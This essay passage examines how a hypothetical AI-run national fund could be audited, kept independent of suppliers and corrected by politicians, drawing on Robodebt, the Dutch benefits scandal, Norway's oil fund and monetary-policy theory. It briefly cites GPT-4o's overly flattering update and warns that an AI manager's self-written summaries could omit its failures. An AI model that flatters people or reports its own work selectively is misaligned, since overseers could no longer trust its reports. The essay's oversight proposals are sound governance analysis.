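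The largest recent exercise, EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), compared how well governments had prepared for AI. Twelve national audit offices worked on it from May 2024 to December 2025. Every country reported a shortage of AI experts and relied on outside companies for computing infrastructure. Many governments reported higher productivity, but they did not consistently evaluate their projects, so those claims are hard to verify. In its August 2026 strategy, the British office aims to go further and audit AI-enabled services routinely.

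### Two errors that lasted for years

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long a simple automated error can last. From 2015 the government compared the fortnightly income that welfare recipients had reported with their yearly income in tax records. It often divided the yearly figure by 26 and assumed that people had earned the same amount every fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging put her income at A$500 a fortnight all year, so she appeared to have hidden A$500 in each fortnight on benefits. The government sent her a debt notice and left her to prove it wrong.

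According to the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. The recipients noticed the errors first, because they had the payslips, and by early 2017 they were comparing their cases online. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that one of these debts had no legal basis. The department did not appeal. The decision was unpublished and did not bind the department in other cases, so the department continued the scheme.

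A Senate committee recommended suspending the scheme that June, but the government refused. It did not concede that averaging was unlawful until November 2019, when a case reached the Federal Court. The court later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. Several of the ministers involved had left parliament by the time the royal commission reported in July 2023, eight years after the scheme began.

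The Dutch childcare benefit scandal took a similar course. The tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded back years of benefits. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) describes one mother who received her demand in 2012, seven years before the public learned that the office used a self-learning algorithm to pick out suspects. The algorithm treated dual nationality and low income as signs of risk. The national ombudsman had criticised the tax office in 2017, but journalists, a lawyer and two members of parliament had to work persistently to expose the scale of the problem. The government resigned in January 2021.

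Software was only part of the cause. The tax office introduced its risk-scoring system in 2013, so it cannot have produced that mother's letter. Officials also reclaimed a whole year's benefit over small mistakes, and the highest administrative court accepted this until 2019. Even after the resignation, the Dutch privacy regulator wrote in its report for 2023 that "very little has changed", according to DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

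In both countries, each victim knew about only one case, while the agency alone could see the pattern and had reasons not to look. An AI manager's mistakes could last even longer, because most of its victims would never get a letter. If the invented fund's country had 20 million people and the manager wasted 10 billion, each citizen would lose 500 and receive no notice of it. Refused companies and dismissed workers would complain about good decisions as well as bad ones, so auditors would have to search for errors themselves.

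### Auditing an AI manager's decisions

Auditors do not need a full explanation of how an AI manager reaches its decisions to do this. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines auditability as the capacity of a system to undergo systematic, independent evaluation against set standards, whether or not anyone can explain how the system works. Such an evaluation depends on documentation, traceable data and access to logs, which the fund has to arrange before the manager makes its first decision.

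The fund should first keep a full record of each decision. If the AI manager refuses to finance a factory, the record should include the application, any news or data the manager looked up, its instructions and settings, the exact version of the model, its answer, and any change a person made afterwards. The audit office should hold its own copy. Each record can include a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that the fingerprints no longer match if someone edits or deletes a record.

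The auditor can then replay decisions by giving the same model the same inputs. Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, the auditor should replay each decision twice. If the records are complete, a replay should match the original about as often as the two replays match each other. Suppose the auditor replays 500 decisions and the two replays agree in 475 of them, but the first replay matches the original in only 400. That difference is far too large to be chance, so either the records leave something out or the fund was running a different system from the one it handed over.

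Next, the auditor changes one fact at a time. If 300 companies from a poor region were refused capital, the auditor can move them on paper to a rich region and rerun their applications. The auditor also reruns the applications unchanged, to avoid mistaking the model's own variability for bias. If the manager approves 30 companies with the region changed and 27 without, the region made little difference and most of the 30 approvals came from variability. Riksrevisjonen also notes that facts about a case are often related. No factory in a rich region has the wages and land prices of a poor one, so the manager's decision about such a factory may mean little.

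The supplier will hold some of the evidence, such as records of how it trained the model, when it changed the model and what faults other customers reported. An audit office's legal powers usually cover public bodies and may not extend to a private company, especially a foreign one. The fund should therefore write the auditor's access into the contract. Norwegian auditors already ask whether agencies have agreements with their suppliers on logging, backups, access and changes to the system.

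Finally, the auditor publishes an opinion. Financial auditors can choose from standard forms: they approve the accounts, approve them with exceptions, reject them, or state that they lacked the evidence to judge. Nothing comparable exists for AI, and the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that people do not agree on what an "algorithmic audit" is. Some use the term for a company's assessment of itself. A legislature should therefore specify the questions the auditor must answer, such as whether the records were complete, how many sampled decisions broke the mandate, and whether the fund's controls worked. It should also require the auditor to publish the share of decisions that nobody could replay.

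### When replay fails

That share could be large, because the AI supplier may have retired the model that approved a factory long before the factory fails. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* makes the related point that AI systems keep changing and so have no "final version" to validate.

The fund could require the supplier to deposit a copy of each model, and the software needed to run it, with an independent custodian. Suppliers may resist because the model is their most valuable secret. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* (2025) to keep its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but keeping a model does not give a foreign auditor access to run it. If the supplier refuses, the auditor should at least replay a large sample before each model retires. The auditor could then detect missing records and bias, but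 could not use the replay to answer questions that arise only when a factory fails.

Replay has other limits even if the fund has kept the model. If the AI manager negotiated with a company, the auditor can reproduce the AI's first offer but not how the company would have replied to a different one. If the model keeps learning from its work, it will have changed by the next day, so auditors need the fund to have saved a copy after every update. A successful replay confirms only that the system would make the same decision again. In Robodebt, a replay would have produced the same wrong debt every time, so auditors would still have had to compare the calculation with the law.

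### Reports, hearings and citizens' panels

Few members of parliament will read an audit of 500 replays, and even fewer citizens will, so the fund could publish its reports in layers. A citizen might get two pages on what the fund earned, what it paid out, its largest decisions and its worst mistakes. A parliamentary committee would get perhaps a hundred pages, and the auditor every record. Each claim in the short version should cite the evidence in the longer ones, and the auditor should check a random selection, because a summary the AI manager wrote could leave out whatever made it look bad.

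Norway's fund already lists the companies it invests in and discloses its votes five days before shareholder meetings, with a reason when it opposes a company's board. Published holdings let outsiders raise questions that managers have missed or avoided. In August 2025, after public criticism of the fund's Israeli investments, the bank had to explain itself to the ministry. It also promised to share its AI monitoring tools with the council that gives ethical advice on the fund, according to European Pensions' *Norges Bank strengthens coordination with Council on Ethics amid Israeli scrutiny*. Those critics needed to know only what a company did, but a list of holdings would not help anyone spot a promising factory that never got built. An AI manager should therefore also publish the large applications it refuses, with reasons, if the applicant agrees.

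Parliament can also question people in public. Nicolai Tangen, who runs the Norwegian fund, appeared before the Storting's finance committee in May 2026 (*Opening statement at the hearing on the Government Pension Fund*, 2026). If an AI manager made the decisions, the fund's chief executive could say that the system decided and the supplier built it. The law should therefore name one person who has the power to stop the system and must answer for it. That person should have to bring replays of any decisions the committee selects in advance. The committee could also question the AI manager, but a fluent answer would be weak evidence of why it acted, and nobody can dismiss it for misleading parliament.

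Citizens' panels could help with matters of judgment. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly brought together 99 randomly chosen people between 2016 and 2018 to hear experts and make recommendations on subjects including abortion. A similar panel could consider how much the fund should pay out now, or how to weigh a town's jobs against lower prices elsewhere. It would be poorly placed to judge a risk model, but it could test whether the fund's published reasons make sense to ordinary readers, and choose some of the cases for the auditor to replay. *Understanding algorithms* (2021), by the Dutch auditors, recommended that the government pay more attention to citizens' questions about algorithms. The fund should have to answer the panel in writing, because without a right to a reply the panel would soon become a way for the fund to appear to consult the public.

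### The objection that others will trade on the information

Fund managers have a good reason to keep some decisions secret for a while. Suppose a fund wants to buy shares worth 2 billion in a foreign company, at 100 million a day, and publishes its plan after the first day. If other investors rush to buy and the price rises 3 percent, the remaining 1.9 billion of shares will cost an extra 57 million. Sales carry the same risk. RTÉ reports that Norway's fund uses language models to screen companies within 24 hours of first investing in them, and that in several cases it sold its shares before the wider market reacted to the problems found. If the fund had announced its suspicions first, it would have received a lower price.

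Delayed publication deals with most of this. The fund could send its reasons to the auditor at once and publish them three months after it finished trading. On the day of the decision, it could also publish their digital fingerprint, which reveals nothing about the contents. When the reasons came out, anyone could recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that nobody had rewritten them since. The delay should depend on the type of decision.

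| Decision | Who learns of it at once | When the public gets the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Buying or selling listed shares | The auditor | Three months after the last trade |
| Refusing a company capital | The company and the auditor | After a year, without trade secrets |
| Approving a merger or a large closure | The auditor and the competition authority | Before the decision takes effect |
| Changing the AI model or its instructions | The board and the auditor | A general description at once, details after the next change |

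Delaying publication does not remove the risk entirely. After a few years, outsiders could train their own model on the published reasons and predict what the AI manager would buy next. Applicants could also learn which phrases improved their chances. The fund could limit this by withholding the manager's exact instructions, but a more predictable manager is easier both to audit and to exploit.

The objection is much weaker for domestic investments, because trading ahead of the fund, though unfair, mostly moves money between citizens. Many of the fund's most important domestic decisions, such as choosing a director or closing a steelworks, also involve no trade, so secrecy would not get the fund a better price.

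## Dependence on private suppliers of AI and risk software

Much of what an auditor of an AI manager needs to inspect would be on computers the fund does not own. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, describes the AI supply chain in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The chain has five layers: chips, cloud data centres, training data, base models (large general-purpose models that others build on) and the applications people use. An AI-run fund would also need market data and a risk platform, the software that adds up what the fund owns and estimates what it could lose.

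Suppose an AI manager considers buying 5 billion of a steelmaker's bonds. A data company supplies the bonds' price and the steelmaker's accounts. The base model processes this data on chips that probably come from Nvidia, in a data centre probably owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The risk platform then calculates how the purchase would change the whole portfolio and whether it would break a limit. If any of these suppliers fails, the manager has to wait or buy the bonds without a check.

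The Financial Stability Board considers chips the most concentrated layer of the AI supply chain, but a few companies also dominate the cloud. It cites a 2024 survey of British financial firms in which the three largest cloud suppliers had about three-quarters of the business. The top three suppliers of AI models accounted for 44 percent of the model suppliers that firms named, up from 18 percent two years earlier. The large technology companies increasingly sell chips, cloud services and models together, sometimes on terms that discourage customers from mixing suppliers. A fund that wanted to change its model might therefore have to change its cloud supplier too.

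### BlackRock's Aladdin

The best-known risk platform is Aladdin, owned by BlackRock, which managed $14 trillion in assets at the end of 2025. A client loads its holdings into Aladdin, which combines them with data on each security to estimate how the portfolio would respond to changes such as higher interest rates. In Institutional Investor's *Can Anyone Bury BlackRock*, BlackRock executive Rob Goldstein says clients can also model a trade before making it, record it afterwards and check that the portfolio complies with its rules. On the ladder of delegation, Aladdin gives advice and helps with execution.

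One of the main calculations for bonds uses duration, roughly the percentage of its value a bond loses when interest rates rise by one percentage point. A 100 billion portfolio with a duration of 7 would lose about 7 billion. Duration can be hard to estimate, for example when homeowners may repay the mortgages behind a bond early. If a platform wrongly put the duration at 5, every client that relied on the estimate would expect a portfolio of this size to lose about 5 billion instead of 7 billion.

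In 2020, BlackRock's Aladdin platform held $21.6 trillion of assets from only a third of its 240 clients, according to Finadium's *FT: BlackRock's Aladdin under scrutiny for crowding risk*, a summary of a Financial Times report. That was equal to about 10 percent of the world's stocks and bonds, and the total for all clients was higher. The clients included BlackRock's rivals Vanguard and State Street, Japan's government pension fund, and Apple, Microsoft and Alphabet. People often say that Aladdin runs $21 trillion, but the clients made their own investment decisions, so the figure does not measure money that BlackRock or its software controls.

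*BlackRock Pushes Aladdin* (Markets Media, 2017) gives an older figure of $18 trillion, which counted the assets of more than 85 asset managers. The two totals cover different clients, so revenue is a better guide to growth than the difference between them. BlackRock's annual report for 2025 puts revenue from technology and subscriptions at $2.0 billion, up 24 percent in a year. Most of that revenue came from Aladdin, but part of the increase came from Preqin, a supplier of data on private companies and funds that BlackRock bought in March 2025 for about $3.2 billion. A fund could now be buying both its data and its risk estimates from BlackRock, a competitor.

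BlackRock depends on suppliers too. Aladdin's data service uses a system from Snowflake, a data company that itself runs on the large commercial clouds. A fund that bought its risk platform and its base model from different companies might discover during an outage that both used the same data centre.

### Losing access

A short outage would do a national capital fund little harm in normal times. The invented fund invests 300 billion of new capital a year, or 1.2 billion per working day, mostly in projects that take years. A model failure during a crash, or halfway through a large sale, would be far more dangerous. Other investors already rely on AI enough for outages to affect trading. The Financial Stability Board cites a study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices.

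Suppliers can also withdraw a model on purpose. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf, which makes programming tools, had less than five days' notice, according to its chief executive. It could offer its customers other models, but a fund that could not act without Claude would, given the same notice, have had to either stop all new investment or hand management to a replacement it had hardly tested. On 13 February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT about two weeks after announcing the date, though companies that had connected their own software to the model kept access for the time being.

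Governments can cut off access to a model for reasons unrelated to how well it works. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its limits on using them for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department got six months to switch, while other agencies were to stop at once. A federal judge temporarily blocked the order in late March, by which time an agency that had stopped at once would have gone about a month without the models. Six months might be enough for a fund to test another model on invented cases, but it is far too short to see how that model's investments turn out.

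A small country would have even less say if the order came from a foreign government or a foreign company. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies from using its services if they are more than half owned from places where it does not offer them, such as China, wherever the companies operate. If the invented fund's country ever came under such a rule, the AI manager would lose access to its model, and most of the companies it managed, including their foreign subsidiaries, would lose access on the same day.

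### Changed models and higher prices

A supplier can also change how a model behaves without withdrawing it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions about whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84 to 51 percent, though the newer version did better on some other tasks. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. An AI manager with that fault might too readily accept optimistic forecasts from companies applying for capital.

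The fund could detect a large change by giving the model the same 1,000 old applications every morning. If the model normally approves about 200 of them, the count would typically differ by at most 18 from one morning to the next by chance, so a jump to 260 would be strong evidence that something had changed. The test would probably miss a change that affected only rare decisions, such as those on very large mergers.

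Overcharging is a smaller worry than a bad model update. Suppose that switching suppliers would cost a 10 trillion fund 3 billion in testing and disruption, and that the fund would then keep the new supplier for five years. The present supplier could charge almost 600 million a year more than a rival before the fund gained by leaving. That is about 0.006 percent of the fund's value each year. A bad model update that lost 1 percent of the fund's value would cost 100 billion, as much as about 167 years of overcharging at that rate.

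### When many investors use the same model

Shared software can make investors sell together even if none copies the others. Suppose ten investors each hold 100 billion of company bonds and use the same platform, which estimates risk by multiplying the holding by its expected volatility. Each investor limits this risk to 8 billion, so at an expected volatility of 8 percent, all ten are at their limit. If the platform raises its estimate to 10 percent, each may hold only 80 billion, and together they must sell 200 billion. If the investors used separate models and only two raised their estimates to 10 percent, those two would sell 40 billion and the other eight might buy.

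The Financial Stability Board (FSB) wrote in October 2025 that there was still "little empirical evidence" of AI-driven correlations affecting market outcomes. Few of the authorities it surveyed collected data on such correlations, and there was no direct measure of how AI models interact, so regulators could miss the problem even if it existed. The FSB suggests counting how many institutions use each widely used model, which would at least show regulators where to look.

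In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee had language models play a trading game that economists had earlier run with finance professionals. Each trader received a private hint about an asset's value and could see what others had done. The models relied more on their own hints than the professionals had and were less inclined to copy other traders, which gives some reason for optimism. But ten funds that use one model to read the same company report have no separate hints to rely on, and they may all make the same mistake. Barton's cryptocurrency accounts, which crowded into the same trades, are closer to that case.

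According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank of England's financial policy committee has since warned that many AI agents responding to similar information could amplify volatility and make assets harder to sell. The warning describes a plausible mechanism, not a measured effect.

If private investors used the same model as the invented fund, then when the AI manager tried to sell shares, the most likely buyers would have received the same advice to sell. Their trades would also no longer provide an independent check on the fund's valuations.

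### Rules on critical suppliers

Financial regulators normally supervise banks and investment firms, and oversee their suppliers only indirectly, through those firms. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, financial firms must keep a register of their technology suppliers, secure rights of access and audit in contracts for important services, and plan how they would leave those suppliers. European supervisors can also designate a supplier as critical, inspect it directly and recommend changes. They can fine a supplier that refuses to give them information. If a supplier ignores their recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, order its customers to suspend the service. Such an order would interrupt a fund that could not act without its model, just as any other loss of the service would.

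DORA's definition of a technology service looks broad enough to include access to an AI model. But the first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, named 19 companies, and OpenAI, Anthropic and BlackRock were not among them. The list did include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so supervisors can examine the data centres where many models run. They have much less access to the companies that decide how a model behaves and when to retire it.

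The UK's rules took effect in the same month as DORA. The Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten financial stability, and regulators can then set binding rules for it and require tests and incident reports. The law does not exclude AI developers. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any supplier.

Bank of England officials differ on what should come next. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, said in June 2026, "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and signalled that AI would need its own rules (Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026)). Three months later the governor, Andrew Bailey, wrote that testing and "credible points of intervention" had to come before regulation (The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England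 warns*).

Bailey also chairs the FSB, which published draft guidance on AI in June 2026. It covers AI suppliers' performance and transparency, concentration in the supply chain, and business continuity plans, according to Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not intend the guidance as an international standard or write it for the risks of frontier models.

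A national fund might fall outside all of these rules. DORA applies to a fixed list of financial firms that does not include central banks, and a central bank runs Norway's fund. The legislature would have to copy the useful parts into the fund's own law, starting with the audit rights and the exit plan. It could not give itself power over a foreign developer, but it could forbid the fund from using a model whose developer refused inspection.

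### Four ways to depend less on one supplier

| Remedy | Main cost | What it helps with | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two commercial suppliers | Running and testing two systems | Outages, withdrawal, price | A shared cloud, government or mistake |
| An open-weight model on the fund's own computers | Hardware, staff, usually a weaker model | Withdrawal, unannounced changes | Chips and future versions |
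| A publicly owned model | Training, repeated every year or two | Foreign control, price | Falling behind, political pressure |
| A contract for a frozen version | A fee to the supplier | Unannounced changes | Government bans, ageing |

A second supplier offers less protection if both suppliers use the same cloud. Suppose each supplier is unavailable on 1 percent of working days, or 2.5 days a year. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down together about once in 40 years. If half of each supplier's failures come from a cloud they share, both will be down together more than one day a year. The Financial Stability Board also warns that too many suppliers can make a firm's systems hard to manage.

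The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone with suitable computers can run a copy that no supplier can switch off or alter. In July 2025, 6 of the top 25 language models on a public leaderboard had open licences, though the Financial Stability Board judged that closed models generally performed better. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A gap of a few months matters little for choosing factories that will run for decades. The greater risk is that developers stop publishing weights, because a fund could not force them to continue and would have to rely on the models it already had. Published weights may also contain faults that nobody has a duty to fix.

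Switzerland has shown that a public body can train a model. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025 and published its training data and methods as well as its weights. It was well behind the leading commercial models at the time. A public model is the most expensive remedy, because the state would have to pay for a new one whenever the old one fell too far behind. The developers would also need some protection from ministers who wanted to influence the fund.

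Contracts for frozen versions are much cheaper. Suppliers already sell access to dated versions of their models but eventually retire them. Anthropic, for example, promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. The fund would need several years' notice, and preferably the right to run a deposited copy if the supplier failed or withdrew. But a frozen model goes out of date, and any security flaw in it remains until someone replaces the model. A court might also refuse to enforce the contract if the supplier's own government had forbidden the service.

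For a fund of this size, the cost of a standby model is easy to justify. If an open-weight model on the fund's own computers cost 2 billion a year, it would pay for itself by preventing one loss of 100 billion every 50 years. But the fund would have to run real applications through the standby every week and compare its answers with the main model's, because staff who had never used it would have little reason to trust it if the main model became unavailable.

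## Independence from politicians and the power to correct

A standby model protects a fund from its supplier, but not from its own government. Ministers could use a fund that owns most companies to keep a factory open until after an election, or draw on it to avoid raising taxes. Legislatures therefore usually limit politicians' control over public funds. But an AI manager may be wrong in ways that nobody foresaw, and then elected politicians have the best claim to correct it. The limits that stop ministers from misusing the fund also slow down their efforts to fix it.

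### Why governments tie their own hands

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why even a well-meaning government can gain by limiting its own future choices. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it would like people to believe that it will never build dams there. But people know that the government will want to protect any houses once they exist, so they build there anyway and the government then builds the dams. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the plan that was best in advance is no longer best when the time comes.

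The invented fund would have this problem with failing companies, which take more risks if they expect a rescue, and with the payout to citizens, which governments would like to raise before an election. Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, told parliament in October 2025 that many other countries with large resource revenues had spent too much, too fast (Stortinget, 2025).

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff proposed handing decisions to someone who feels the temptation less than the public does. A simple version of the model has a central bank that chooses inflation π after the public has formed its expectation πᵉ. A shock u, such as a fall in exports, also affects output, which differs from its normal level by

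y = π − πᵉ + u.

The government would like output to be k above normal, so it minimises π² + λ(y − k)², where π is inflation, y is output relative to normal, and λ is the weight it gives to output. Once expectations are fixed, a little extra inflation seems worth the gain in output. But the public expects this, so inflation averages λk and output is no higher on average. When a shock u arrives, the bank offsets part of it, and output changes by u/(1 + λ). Suppose k is 2 percent and the shock is −4 percent.

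| Weight the central banker gives to output | Average inflation | Fall in output after the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1, the same as the government | 2% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 3.2% |
| 0 | 0% | 4% |

Rogoff showed that the best central banker is stricter about inflation than the government but still cares somewhat about output. By the same logic, a fund manager who cared only about the distant future would refuse every political favour but would also do too little in a real emergency.

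Susanne Lohmann added an override in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). In her model, the government can overrule the central banker but suffers a loss when it does. It therefore puts up with small disagreements, and in a severe crisis the banker gives way to avoid being overruled. Suppose a government would accept the embarrassment and lost votes from overruling the fund's manager only if more than 20 billion were at stake. It would leave a mistake of 5 billion alone and correct one of 100 billion. But it would also overrule the manager for a corrupt purpose that was worth 50 billion to it. A good override therefore has to make a government suffer more for abusing it than for using it to correct a mistake.

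Bennett McCallum's more basic objection, in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995), was that delegation only moves the problem, because a government that cannot keep a promise about inflation may also break its promise to leave the central bank alone.

### What happens when politicians direct public funds

In *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2013), Shai Bernstein, Josh Lerner and Antoinette Schoar examined more than 2,600 investments by 29 funds. Funds with politicians in their governance invested more at home. They also tended to buy into industries with high share prices relative to profits, and those valuations tended to fall over the following year. In *Political Representation and Governance* (2018), Aleksandar Andonov, Yael Hochberg and Joshua Rauh found that American public pension funds with more state officials on their boards did worse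 in private equity, although these officials had relatively good financial training.

Neither study proves that politicians caused the poor results, since countries with weaker institutions may both put politicians on boards and invest badly. The link is clearer in the worst cases, such as 1MDB, a Malaysian state fund whose major decisions needed the written approval of the prime minister, Najib Razak. American prosecutors later alleged that officials and their associates had diverted more than $4.5 billion from the fund, and a Malaysian court convicted Najib in 2020.

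Ireland's experience is harder to judge. An independent commission ran its National Pensions Reserve Fund, which was saving for pensions due from 2025. When Irish banks were collapsing in 2009, parliament let the finance minister direct the fund's investments, and over the next few years the fund put €20.7 billion into two of the banks. Many people would call this a proper use of public savings, since an elected government was responding to a national emergency. But the episode also supports McCallum, because the fund's independence lasted only until the government badly needed the money.

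### The democratic case against insulation

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy may give power to officials whom voters cannot remove. He supports independent central banks only under certain conditions. The legislature must be able to state a clear goal, and the public's preferences about it must be fairly settled. Governments must have a real problem keeping their promises, and there must be good reason to expect the agency's tools to work. The agency must not make big choices about values or who gains and who loses. Tucker also wants the law to settle in advance who decides what in an emergency.

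Norway's foreign portfolio meets these conditions fairly well. The invented fund's domestic decisions mostly do not, because they determine who loses, as in a choice between a town's steelworks and cheaper steel for everyone else. Central banks also move money between savers and borrowers when they set interest rates, so the last condition is a matter of degree, but they do not choose which town loses its steelworks. An AI manager would also struggle to meet the condition on tools, since nobody has yet tested one on decisions about closures or new factories. A legislature could reasonably shield the fund's foreign investments from ministers while keeping more control over its domestic decisions.

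### How Norway suspended its own ethics rules

Norway corrected its fund in 2025, and people still disagree about whether it was acting democratically or giving in to foreign pressure. Until then, an independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and recommended which ones the fund should exclude. Norges Bank's board made the final decisions and usually followed the recommendations. The council published its full reasons after the fund had sold its shares in the company.

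In August 2025 the fund sold its stake in Caterpillar, an American maker of bulldozers. The council had found that Israeli authorities were using the machines for "widespread unlawful destruction of Palestinian property" (The New Arab's *US 'very troubled' by Norway wealth fund's divestment from Caterpillar*). The US State Department objected. Senator Lindsey Graham suggested imposing tariffs and refusing visas to people who run such funds (Jewish Insider's *Graham floats retaliatory tariffs, visa restrictions over Norway BDS move* (2025)). Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Graham that the sale was not a political decision (Bloomberg's *Norway’s Leader Defends Wealth Fund in Message to US Senator* (2025)).

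Two months later politicians did step in. On 23 October Stoltenberg told parliament that the council was examining some of the world's largest companies. According to Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025), he said afterwards the Caterpillar decision had risked becoming a "template" for selling technology shares worth up to $230 billion. That was about 11 percent of the fund. In the debate on 4 November, Henrik Asheim of the Conservatives said the fund would have been worth 1,140 billion kroner less if it had not held the seven largest companies over the previous five years (Stortinget's *Stortingstidende*, 2025).

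Parliament suspended ethical exclusions that day by 85 votes to 17, with the governing Labour Party relying on the right-wing opposition. Three days later, the finance ministry issued temporary rules under powers it already had in the fund's law. Finansdepartementet's *Midlertidige endringer av det etiske rammeverket mv. for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2025) shows that the ministry left the ethical criteria unchanged but removed the step that enforced them. The council could still investigate companies but had to pass its findings to the bank without recommending exclusion. The bank could then question the company, vote its shares or sell within its ordinary mandate. By October 2026 there had been no divestments under this arrangement, according to MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*.

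The government also appointed a nine-member commission led by Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor. In its report of 15 October 2026, the commission proposed that the council should continue to assess companies but no longer recommend what to do about them. Norges Bank would choose the response and would normally try to influence a company before excluding it (NHH, *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics*, 2026). Under the proposal, the fund could again buy shares in nuclear-weapons makers from allied countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, in practice the United States, Britain and France. Financial considerations could sometimes outweigh ethical ones (Tveitdal, *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, 2026).

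Accounts of the report differ on what would be public. NHH, the business school where one of the commission's members teaches, writes that the reasons for exclusions would stay public. *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (Tollersrud, 2026) says the council's advice would not stay public. HotNews' *Norvegia pregătește schimbări majore pentru fondul său suveran*, which relays a Reuters report, says the bank would decide whether and when to publish the council's assessments. If all three are right, citizens would learn why the bank had excluded a company, but might never learn that the council had found serious fault with a company the bank kept.

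The ministry plans to present its own proposal in spring 2027, after a public consultation. The commission's ideas already have enough support in parliament to pass if the minority government adopts them.

### Two readings of the suspension

A defender of the suspension can argue that it was a textbook correction. Parliament had always wanted a broad global fund, and a rule it had endorsed seemed about to force the fund out of the world's largest companies. Elected members debated the problem in public, voted on the record and asked experts for a better rule. They changed the procedure for every company instead of ordering the bank to buy or sell particular shares. Labour's Frode Jacobsen said in the debate that neither parliament nor the finance minister should pick the fund's companies. The opposition had also wanted changes before the Caterpillar sale, and the Conservatives had proposed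 in June a full review of the guidelines.

Critics point to the timing of the suspension. In May the finance ministry rejected a proposal to let the fund buy shares in large arms makers. A deputy minister said it was too early for a thorough revision and that nobody should change the ethical criteria ad hoc (Forbes Hrvatska's *Norveška suspendirala preporuke o prodaji etički sporne imovine*). After the American threats, parliament suspended exclusions within 12 days of Stoltenberg's statement. Ingrid Fiskaa of the Socialist Left said fear of Trump's reaction was "without doubt" a motive (Investor.bg's *Норвегия замразява етичните съображения за инвестиции на инвестиционния си фонд*), but the government denied it. Her party's leader, Kirsti Bergstø, asked in the debate whether blocking sales and shielding technology companies did not itself politicise the fund.

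Both readings may be correct, since a parliament can be afraid and still have a good reason to act. The suspension itself seems defensible as democratic control, because a rushed sale of a tenth of the fund would have been hard to undo. Some of the commission's proposals are harder to defend that way. The commission wants particular care taken over excluding the largest companies, because that would cost the most. Most of those companies are American technology firms, so the ethical limits would be weakest where a powerful foreign government would press hardest. Publishing less would also make it difficult for voters to notice if the bank gave in to that pressure. The commentator Martin Sandbu, whom Tollersrud cites, called the weakening of the council an invitation to domestic and foreign interests to press harder. However, a public blacklisting by the world's largest fund can seriously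 damage a company.

The council's chair, Brandtzæg, has said he will resign if the government adopts the proposals. He argues that the old model helped take politics out of decisions on exclusion, according to ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026).

### Designs for an override

Several countries have tried to write laws that let governments overrule the central bank only when they should. Canada's is the best known. In 1961 the government clashed with James Coyne, governor of the Bank of Canada, over high interest rates, and he resigned. A 1967 law makes clear that the government has final responsibility. After consulting the governor and getting the cabinet's approval, the finance minister may issue a written directive that states a specific policy for a specific period. The bank must comply, and the minister must publish the directive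 at once and present it to parliament, normally within 15 days. No minister has issued such a directive.

New Zealand's central bank law of 1989 let the government publicly replace the bank's objective for up to 12 months at a time. The government has a weaker power over the country's sovereign fund. The finance minister may tell the fund's board in writing what the government expects on risk and return, but may not direct it to invest imprudently, and the board only has to take the letter into account. In 2009 the minister, Bill English, used this power to ask the board to look for more opportunities to invest in New Zealand. The request was public, and the board remained free to reject a bad investment.

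A published directive works well against a faulty manager, because one minister can act within days. It protects against political capture only if publicity deters the government from misusing it. A government that wants to save a popular factory might be proud to publish the order, and one that controls the press has little to fear from publishing it.

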